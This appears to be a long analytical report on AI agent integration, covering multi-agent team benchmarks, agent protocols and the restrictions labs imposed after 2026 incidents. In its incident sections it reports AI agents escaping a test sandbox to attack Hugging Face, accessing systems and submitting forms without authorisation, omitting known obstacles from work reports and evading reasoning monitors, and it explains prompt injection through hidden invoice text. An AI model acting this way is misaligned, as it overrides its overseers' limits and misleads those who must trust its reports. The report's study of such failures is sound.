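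| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +28.2 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +3.5 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +2.9 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +0.6 |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −1.1 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −22.2 |

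The table makes teams look better than they typically were, because it shows only the best of the four kinds of team on each benchmark. Averaged over all four kinds and all six benchmarks, the change from using a team was close to zero.

The two extreme results come from tasks that differ in how easily they can be split among agents. To analyse a company, one agent can read regulatory news while another searches its official filings and a third looks at its operations. They can work without waiting for each other, and the lead agent combines what they find. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite on the grid, and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were pointless, since the lookup is instant and every agent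 can see the inventory. The messages between agents also used up tokens they needed for the task.

Financial analysis and Minecraft crafting score 0.41 and 0.42 on the paper's 0-to-1 scale of task complexity, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents stops paying once a single agent scores above about 45%. They got this figure from a regression, a formula fitted to the results, which predicts a system's score from the model, the task and the way the agents coordinate. The part that concerns the number of agents is

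0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score on that task, measured in standard deviations above the average. More agents help when the expression is positive and hurt when it is negative. It equals zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which the paper converts to a score of roughly 45%.

The 45% threshold is a rough estimate. The single agents' average score was about 46%, so a threshold above that average should be slightly higher than 45%. The 0.040 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. If the other number stayed the same, the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to nearly 0.7 above it.

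The decline is also uncertain. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. After correcting for this, the researchers could no longer be confident in the −0.236, the estimate of how much less useful extra agents become as P rises. They describe the capability finding as their most robust because another term survived the correction. But that term reflects systems scoring higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which would be true whether or not teams lose their advantage.

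The researchers also checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of them. This is encouraging, although each used only 20 tasks, so each score could easily be off by 20 points.

A smaller experiment in the same paper varied team size from one agent to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. This fits the idea that better models need fewer partners, but the experiment compared only two models.

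The threshold applies to a model's score on a particular task, which depends on how hard the task is as well as how good the model is. If people give better models harder work, the models' scores may stay below 45% and teams may stay useful. For example, the best agents still fully complete only about a third of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. But many of those tasks consist of long sequences of dependent steps, and teams did worst on that kind of task.

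### A test with customers

In all six benchmarks, the agent works on its task without dealing with a user. A customer-service agent has to deal with a customer who reveals information gradually and may ask for things the company doesn't allow. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule in this setting, with a language model playing the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. In the phone tasks, the customer also has tools and can change settings on the phone.

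The single agent both talked to the customer and used the company's database. In the team, a lead agent planned and talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy adviser answered questions about the company's rules. The team's token limit was four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

The main results cover 13 model-company pairs. With the same simulated customer throughout, the team did worse in 12 of them and about equally well in the other. In the 12 pairs that Yang and Shi used for their main estimate, the team scored 28 points lower on average. In the worst case, with Gemini 3 Flash at the phone company, success fell from 91.3% to 10.7%.

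The rule predicts that teams should help where the single agent is weak. The single agent scored clearly below 45% in only two pairs, and the team scored lower still in both, by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the spending limit, the team still scored 10 points lower in one pair and matched the single agent in the other, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team also did not clearly reduce database changes that broke the rules, although preventing them with a separate policy adviser was the best reason to use a team. Wrongful changes fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The team ran out of tokens in about a third of its conversations.

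However, this team's lead agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, so it often ordered actions that didn't exist or filled in the wrong details. The database agent carried out only 25% of the lead agent's orders for changes exactly as written, although Yang and Shi's preregistered plan required 90%. Showing the lead agent the descriptions raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this team than against teams in general.

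The results also depended on which model played the customer. When a different model took that role, a team of GPT-5-nano agents went from tying the single agent on the airline tasks to beating it by 10 points, the only clear win in the study. The single agent scored below 45% in that case, which is consistent with the rule.

The single agent did at least as well as the team at every capability level Yang and Shi tested with the main simulated customer, but they couldn't determine whether the gap grew as the models became more capable. They estimated that the team lost 0.41 points relative to the single agent for each extra point of capability, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.51 points to a gain of 0.68.

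### What a team should have to beat

In a debate between five agents over three rounds, the model answers 15 times. The fair comparison isn't with one answer from a single agent, because a single agent could also answer many times and submit its most common answer. In *PACE* (2026), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many separate answers cost as many tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

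where K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds and r is the share of one attempt's tokens that goes on the answer rather than the question. The first part counts the answers, and the second counts the cost of reading the other agents' messages. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k = 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.2 = 23. The debate should therefore have to beat a vote among 23 separate answers.

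Debate between AI agents can beat a single answer but still do worse than a simple vote. In a study by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate between five agents 71.5%. A vote among the five agents' first answers, before they had exchanged any messages, was right 74.7% of the time.

The re-examination covers 516 team configurations from nine published studies. The teams scored on average 4.2 points lower than single agents that could vote among several of their own answers or had a matching budget. In 123 cases, a team beat one answer from a single agent and the study also reported a vote. The team's advantage disappeared against the vote in 53 of those cases. These figures don't represent all research on teams, because the nine studies weren't chosen through a systematic search, six of them are sceptical audits,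 and one supplies 180 of the 516 configurations.

A team could have an advantage if its members know different things. *PACE* tests this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Each of five agents saw only part of the evidence about four candidates, and the part they all saw favoured the wrong one. The agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time when they debated, compared with 7.7% when they voted without discussion and the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

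Larger models may be much better at sharing what they know, but a firm that owns all the information can often give one agent access to it instead of dividing it among several. That agent would have access to more of its environment and depend less on other agents, so integration with the environment can increase while integration with other systems decreases.

### Do the gains really shrink?

*PACE* also casts doubt on thresholds such as 45%. A segmented regression, which looks for a point where a trend changes, found none in the results the paper collected. In studies that matched the amount of thinking, single agents did better at every amount except the smallest, whether or not they scored above 45%. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so the same improvement can look smaller when the starting score is high.

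Converting scores to odds shows how large this effect can be. Going from a score of 20% (odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25) to 30% (odds of about 0.43) multiplies the odds by 1.71. A score of 80% has odds of 4, and multiplying those by 1.71 gives 6.86, a score of about 87%. The gain in log odds (the logarithm of the odds) is the same in both cases, but the score rises by 10 points in the first and 7 in the second. As a percentage of the starting score, which is how Kim and colleagues report their headline results, the gains are 50% and 9%.

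A team whose advantage fell from 10 points to 7 as models improved might therefore be helping just as much as before. Which scale to use depends on the purpose. A firm that handles 1,000 invoices cares about the drop in points, because it means the team gets only 70 more invoices right instead of 100. Someone who wants to know whether teamwork itself has become less effective should check both scales.

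The average change can even be negative on one scale and positive on the other. *PACE* looked at nine models fixing software in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Centralised teams scored on average 1.7 points lower than single agents, but their average change in log odds was slightly positive. One weak model, GPT-5-nano, rose from 5% to 35%, which raised the log-odds average considerably.

Chance can also make gains seem to shrink. Suppose a single agent and a team both succeed half the time in the long run. If the single agent happens to score 60%, the team looks 10 points worse, and if the single agent happens to score 40%, the team looks 10 points better. A graph of the team's advantage against the single agent's score would slope downwards even though the two are equally good. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's capability from its work for the other two companies.

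Neither effect explains a real loss. If a team scores 35% where a single agent scores 57%, as in Minecraft, it has done worse on any scale. The likely reasons are that coordination uses up the budget, that messages omit details and that agents talk each other out of correct answers. *PACE* describes the last of these with a simple model. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents start out right, that share changes by

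(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative when p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.18 and b = 0.22, the threshold is exactly 45%. At a starting accuracy of 20%, one round of discussion adds 10 points, and at 80% it removes 14. These probabilities are chosen to match the threshold, so they don't confirm it, but they show how discussion could help weak agents and harm strong ones. An outside check, such as running a program to see whether it works, would raise the threshold by blocking many of the bad changes.

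### Subagents in coding products

Developers have built teams of agents into their products anyway. In Claude Code, for example, the main agent can start subagents, each with its own instructions and an empty memory. A subagent might read 50 files to find where a program calculates tax and report only the answer, which leaves the main agent's memory free for the rest of the task. This benefit is different from having other agents catch mistakes, and models with better memories might need it less.

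Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test, and that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. The comparison doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens, and Anthropic has a financial interest in token use because it sells them. The company thought coding less suitable for teams than research because fewer coding tasks can be split into parts for agents to do at the same time, which agrees with the findings of Kim and colleagues. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, went further in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), arguing that agents working in parallel make conflicting choices because they can't see one another's work.

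Stronger models may also be more useful as subagents than as leaders. In web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams did better with strong subagents and a weak leader than with the reverse, for all three companies' models.

Subagents don't necessarily tighten integration much. They usually work with the tools the main agent already has, so the product connects to no additional outside systems. The developer can also remove them in a later version without asking anyone. But agents sometimes coordinate in ways nobody planned, as many did in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

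### Agents with different owners

None of these experiments involves agents that belong to different people. When a team of agents splits one task, its members share a goal, and whoever built the team can replace it with one agent. A traveller's agent and a hotel's agent can't be merged like this, because neither the traveller nor the hotel wants the other to know their price limit. The traveller's agent also can't accept a booking on the hotel's behalf, however capable it becomes.

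Companies have published standards for communication between agents. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do, where to contact it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives progress reports and a result. MCP gives an agent tools to use, while A2A lets it work with other agents without seeing their tools, memory or instructions.

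Payments need proof that the customer agreed. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the customer can digitally sign a particular basket and price. A customer who won't be present can instead sign limits in advance, such as two concert tickets for at most £150, and the agent can then buy within those limits without asking again. In the same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced a way to buy from shops inside ChatGPT, but by March 2026 OpenAI was letting shops use their own checkouts instead.

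The growth figures mostly come from companies with products to sell. Google counted over 50 partners for A2A at its launch and over 150 organisations a few months later, but a company can support a standard without using it. Salesforce forecasts that the use of multiple agents will grow by 67% by 2027. Adobe, which sells software to online shops, reported that visits to American retail sites from AI tools were 693% higher in the 2025 holiday season than a year earlier. Most of those visits could be people clicking on a chatbot's links, so the figure doesn't measure purchases by agents.

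Agents can also deal with each other more often without any improvement in the models. Suppose that 10% of travellers and 10% of hotels use agents, and that neither group seeks out the other. About 1% of bookings would have an agent on both sides. If both shares rose to 50% with the same models, 25% of bookings would. A fivefold increase in use would therefore produce a 25-fold increase in the share of bookings made between agents.

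Better models might still make people more willing to let an agent negotiate for them, though they have some reason to hesitate. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. In a real market with agents like these, a business that waited for a person to approve each offer would lose sales to faster competitors.

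## When does greater capability lead developers to cut connections?

In 2026, the strongest models often had fewer connections than weaker ones, so greater capability does not always lead to tighter integration. OpenAI and Anthropic kept some of their best models from the public, disconnected others from the internet and paused training on some. They did so mostly because the models had become good at breaking into computer systems and sometimes did it without permission.

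### Strong models for a few customers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reports. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or a thief exploit it, so Anthropic chose who could use the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that the company opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations in June and suspended its latest models later that month. By the end of August, selected partners could use Mythos 5 without the filters that block prohibited hacking in Anthropic's generally released models.

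OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra follow its Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model at this level. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions at first, and more defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

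OpenAI also added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while through the API the task stops. OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running tasks. An Astra agent could therefore have less freedom in practice than a weaker model with the same permissions.

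This rule is more direct evidence about cause than most usage data, because OpenAI wrote it in advance and capability triggers it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar rule for work inside the company. OpenAI's expanded monitoring covers any reinforcement learning run or evaluation that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

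But Astra's restrictions cover a narrow set of functions. Customers can still connect the model to their email, accounts and databases, so the restrictions hardly limit its reach in ordinary office work. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to relax them. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

### The incidents of July to September

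In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a test of how well they could attack computer systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards for the test. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack.

OpenAI responded by barring its most advanced models from any job in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet through a tool. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

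Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models accessed real computer systems without permission. An outside company's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

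Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier environments in which it trains them. The evaluations had resumed by 31 August, but evaluators now have to keep the model offline by default, check the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the model in real time. Most of the training had also resumed, though some environments still needed human review.

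Capability wasn't the only cause of these incidents. In the three that Anthropic reported, the connection was already open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. A weaker model might have used the same connection, but it would probably have done less once it was online.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a model that can call tools) for its most capable models. On 28 September, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of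 work it had done. These failures concern reliability more than raw ability. OpenAI had described the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as its best-aligned model so far.

### Training resumed, but without the internet

| Restriction | Began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | after the July incident | Ended after two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
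| Anthropic's pause in outside cyber evaluations | after the July incidents | Ended by 31 August, with models offline by default |
| OpenAI's pause for its most capable models | September | Ended on 1 October, with no live internet in training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Live internet restricted in Anthropic's internal evaluations | October | No fixed end date |

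The pauses were short. The September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived seven weeks after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. The restrictions on internet access have lasted longer. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will keep its most advanced models offline during training until it considers its safeguards adequate.

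OpenAI built an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web in which models can practise browsing, searching and using applications. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports the company's view that training and most testing don't need the live internet. This is plausible, since developers already trained models to use tools in simulated environments. If OpenAI is right, its models can keep getting more capable with almost no access to outside systems during training.

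The company also explained why partial isolation hadn't been enough. After the Hugging Face incident, it had kept a few connections for tasks such as logging and checking identities. It later asked teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses, and in almost every one of these services they found flaws that gave them limited internet access. A connection such as a logging service can therefore become more dangerous without anyone changing it, because a more capable model may find a flaw that gives it a way out.

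Anthropic cut internet access for a wider range of models. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a review that the company published on 9 October. In one case, Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool returned an error. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations and moved some public tests offline or dropped them.

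Haiku is Anthropic's smallest class of model, and any model with a browser can press the wrong button, so its mistake wasn't a result of exceptional capability. Mythos Preview's case is different because a weaker model might have given up after the same error.

### Hostile instructions

Prompt injection gives developers and their customers another reason to limit what agents can reach. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an attacker might use white text on a white background in an invoice to tell the agent to send the supplier's next payment to a different account. The agent receives both the firm's instructions and the invoice as text, so it may follow the hidden instructions instead of treating the invoice only as information.

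Anthropic explains that an open environment gives attackers more places to put such instructions, while more tools let them do more after an attack succeeds. If an agent reads N items a year, a share h of them contain attacks, a share s of the attacks succeed and each success costs L, the expected yearly loss is

N × h × s × L.

Wider reach raises N, and greater authority raises L. Suppose a firm's agent reads 10,000 messages a year, one in 1,000 is hostile, and 1% of attacks succeed (invented figures). If the agent can only forward messages and each successful attack costs $1,000, the expected loss is $100 a year. If the firm then lets the agent pay invoices, and a successful attack costs $20,000 as a result, the expected loss rises to $2,000 a year. If the firm also lets it browse the web, where it reads another 50,000 pages a year with the same share of attacks, the expected loss rises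 to $12,000 a year.

A better model could reduce this loss by resisting more attacks. If only 0.1% succeeded, the loss would fall sharply to $1,200, but that is still 12 times the loss from the original agent. This calculation also assumes that attackers don't respond, when they would probably put more effort into attacking agents that can make payments.

Anthropic's published tests suggest that resistance to attack has improved. In August 2025, the company reported that attacks on its experimental browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November 2025, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, against an attacker that could adapt its methods, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. The two tests differed, so better models or defences may not explain the whole fall. Both results are also old by late 2026 standards,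 and the company tested its own product. Anthropic acknowledges that no rigorous standard test exists for comparing agents' resistance and that nobody independently verifies companies' results.

A firm can also limit the damage without a better model by separating the agent that reads outside messages from the one that can make payments. The agent that reads the hostile invoice then has no payment tool to misuse, but this protects the firm only if the paying agent doesn't automatically follow the first agent's instructions. In the break-even calculation for unsupervised work, the separation lowers the loss from a failure without raising the chance of success.

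### Websites and suppliers that refuse

Some connections fail because the owner of the other system doesn't want them. In the best-known case, brought by Amazon against Perplexity, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep its Comet browser agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The judge reasoned that a shopper can let Comet use her account but can't authorise it to enter Amazon's computers against the company's wishes. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

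Amazon has good commercial reasons to object to Perplexity's shopping agent. Amazon earns money when shoppers see advertisements and has its own shopping assistant, while Perplexity's agent may go straight to the cheapest product. A better model wouldn't remove this conflict and could worsen it, because an agent that is better at finding bargains is a greater threat to a shop that sells prominent places in its search results.

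Many publishers have similar worries about software that reads their pages without sending them visitors. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner allows them. This rule applies mainly to crawlers, not to agents that act for one person.

Model suppliers can also withdraw access. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date, after SpaceX, whose AI business makes the rival Grok models, bought Cursor. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its models that Windsurf, another coding tool, had, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Neither supplier acted because a model had become too capable to connect, but both decisions give other firms a reason to avoid depending on one supplier. Cursor was better prepared than many because it also offers its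 own model, Composer.

### Closer ties inside the laboratories

Restrictions on customers may hide closer integration within the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the policy, models in training have no live internet access, but staff can connect internally deployed models to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. After internal deployment, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

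A model can therefore be almost completely isolated one month and connected to some of the company's most sensitive systems the next. A customer who can't use that model would see only the restriction.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so they are weak evidence of the exact share. Even a much smaller rise would matter here, because it happened while Anthropic was withholding Mythos and pausing tests. METR later found that Anthropic had several strong models it hadn't released, which fits the same pattern.

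Anthropic restricted some internal connections while others deepened. From early April, the company treated security as its main priority, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Agents may have done a growing share of the research while each had access to fewer systems.

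Containing models has reduced their reach, but it has also made the companies more dependent on AI. OpenAI monitors models with classifiers that inspect their activity at every token and automated investigators that examine anything suspicious. The company estimates that this adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI's agents also found many of the weaknesses in its training environment, and it expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Without these systems, OpenAI would find it much harder to keep its strongest models isolated.

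People still have to intervene when monitoring finds something, and this can take time. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. Staff were then supposed to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. By November, the company had a system, Control Room, that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone gives that instruction.

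### Delays or a lasting limit?

For customers, most of these restrictions have been delays. Within two months, OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was no weaker. OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, places GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI evidently doesn't withhold a model permanently for being highly capable if it thinks the safeguards are good enough.

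Developers may also restore some access if more capable models behave better. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Models were given a very hard task and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests without production safeguards, whereas Astra never did. In a set of requests for prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%.

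GPT-6.2 Astra shows why this trend might not continue. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If models become harder to monitor as they improve, developers will need other safeguards before they can restore the connections they have cut.

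The case for a lasting limit is strongest for models that are still in development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that these models may not have completed their safety training. Developers also deliberately test what they can do with fewer safeguards. If a copy of the web is good enough for training, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain relatively little from restoring live access quickly, even if their safeguards improved.

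Outside pressure could also keep restrictions in place. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI has also given four outside evaluators access to its internal models and monitoring systems. The evaluators could find reasons to keep a model isolated, or give OpenAI better evidence that it can safely connect one.

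Some employees want much stricter limits. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff have discussed keeping future models for internal use only, or no longer training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. This objection is reasonable because such a model might be able to reach many internal systems.

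Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) makes clear that neither company has announced a general halt to releases. Anthropic did, however, delay one stage of pre-training to strengthen security. The best sign of a lasting limit would be a growing capability gap between the models developers use themselves and the models their customers can connect. If the gap stays at a few months, customers will get the same connections later. If developers start to keep whole generations of models for themselves, greater capability will tighten integration inside a few companies and leave everyone else with weaker systems.

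## Would automating most cognitive work require close integration?

Limits on what AI systems can reach would matter less if the systems could do most cognitive work without reaching anything. There is a simple argument that they couldn't:

1. Most cognitive work uses information held in particular places, such as a client file, an inbox or a colleague's head. It ends by changing something, such as a bank balance or a medical record.
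2. An AI system can do this work only if it has access to those places, or if a person carries the information in and the results out.
3. Carrying information is itself cognitive work.
4. Carrying also takes time, so it limits how fast the whole job can go.
5. Therefore nobody can automate nearly all cognitive work without giving AI systems access.

Most of this holds up, but it supports wide reach much better than it supports the other things people mean by close integration.

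### Does a person have to carry the information?

Ordinary software can carry information too. Suppose a hospital runs a script each night that copies the day's referral letters to a separate computer. A model there sorts them by urgency, and another script loads the results into the hospital's live systems in the morning. No person transfers the data, and the model never accesses the live systems directly. But the hospital had to build both links, so the model still has reach, though with a long delay.

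When a person moves information between an AI model and other systems, the share of the work this takes depends on the size of the job. Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to answer a customer, and two of those minutes go to pasting the customer's history into a chatbot and copying the reply back out. A third of the work then remains however good the model is. A market study might take 40 hours, of which writing the brief and filing the result take 40 minutes, or less than 2% of the work.

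A person could therefore be the model's only link to the firm and still hand 98% of the hours over to it. If automating "most" cognitive work means automating more than half of the hours people now spend on it, the argument doesn't prove that AI systems need access. The argument does hold for automating nearly all cognitive work, because that includes many replies that take six minutes.

Better models could increase or reduce the burden of carrying information. They can take on longer jobs, which need less carrying per hour of work, but long jobs tend to need new information along the way. In the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0*, for example, an email could arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim. A person who has to pass on every such email needs to stay available throughout the job.

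### The cost of keeping a person in the job

Amdahl's law gives the size of the delay. If a person keeps a share h of the original work and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. Suppose AI does 90% of a job 50 times faster. The job then takes 0.10 + 0.90/50 = 0.118 of the original time, so it goes about 8.5 times faster.

| Share a person still does | Speed-up if AI is 50 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
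|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 1% | 34 | 100 |

If a person still does 10% of a job, even an instant model can't make the job more than ten times faster than it would be with the person working alone. Cutting the person's share to 1% makes the job 34 times faster than that baseline, even with the slower model.

Real measurements show how large the person's share can be. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, found that an expert took an average of 404 minutes per task. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, which is about 4.5 minutes. But an expert needed 109 minutes to assess the result, and judged it better than a professional's work only 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once and does the task by hand whenever the result isn't good enough, the average time is

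4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

A model that was 90 times faster than an expert therefore made the job only about 1.12 times faster. Trying the model repeatedly raised the speedup to 1.39 times. GPT-4o by itself was 327 times faster than an expert, but its work was so rarely good enough that using it once made the expert slower.

Even if GPT-5's work had always been good enough, the same formula gives a speedup of only about 3.6 times, because the expert would still have spent 109 minutes checking it. A firm can get past that limit only by spending less time on checking. The expert might check faster with practice, since the people who supplied these times were seeing each task for the first time. But if the firm lets the model's results change records or move money unchecked, it has given the model more authority.

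Skipping the check can let serious mistakes through. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts, they rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning that using them could have, for example, insulted a customer or led to a wrong diagnosis. The time savings above don't account for the harm such mistakes could cause.

Firms don't always need speed, either. A company that has 30 days to pay its suppliers gains little from approving an invoice in seconds, and may care much more about how many hours its staff spend on invoices.

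### Access doesn't have to mean tight coupling

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payments a day and a person takes a minute to approve each one. Approvals then take almost 17 hours a day, which is full-time work for two people. If the firm requires approval only for payments above £5,000, and 2% of payments exceed that amount, approvals take 20 minutes. The firm has automated nearly all the work without letting the agent make its largest payments unapproved.

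The firm could also hold every payment for 24 hours, during which anyone in the accounts office could cancel it. The agent would still process 1,000 payments a day, and the delay would create no extra work. So a firm can automate a job almost completely and still keep the coupling loose.

This works badly for jobs that are urgent by nature, such as blocking a stolen card, and for long chains of decisions. If each of 20 steps waits a day for the one before, the whole process takes nearly three weeks. Competition might push a firm to remove these delays, but that reason for tight coupling doesn't follow from automation alone.

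Automating most cognitive work would create some dependence. A firm that uses AI for nearly all its cognitive work would lose a great deal if someone switched the AI off, but it might still be able to recover. It could keep contracts with two suppliers and have people handle one case in 50 by hand, so that some staff still knew how to do the work. That would leave 98% of the work automated. The firm wouldn't have enough staff to take over immediately, but its dependence would be much easier to reverse.

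### How much information do complex tasks need?

The argument also assumes that gathering information is a large part of using AI for complicated work. The September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence, based on a million exchanges from August 2025 between Claude and software that business customers and developers had connected to it through the API.

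About 77% of these exchanges were automated, meaning the customer handed over a task instead of working through it with Claude, compared with about half on Claude.ai. Claude didn't necessarily have authority to act in these cases. For instance, a bank's software could automatically ask Claude to summarise a complaint, and a member of staff could then decide what to do about it.

Appel and colleagues then compared how much text customers sent for each kind of task with how much Claude wrote in reply. Kinds of task with 1% more input had on average 0.38% more output. At that rate, kinds of task with twice the input had only about 30% more output (2^0.38 ≈ 1.3), and twice the output corresponded to roughly six times the input.

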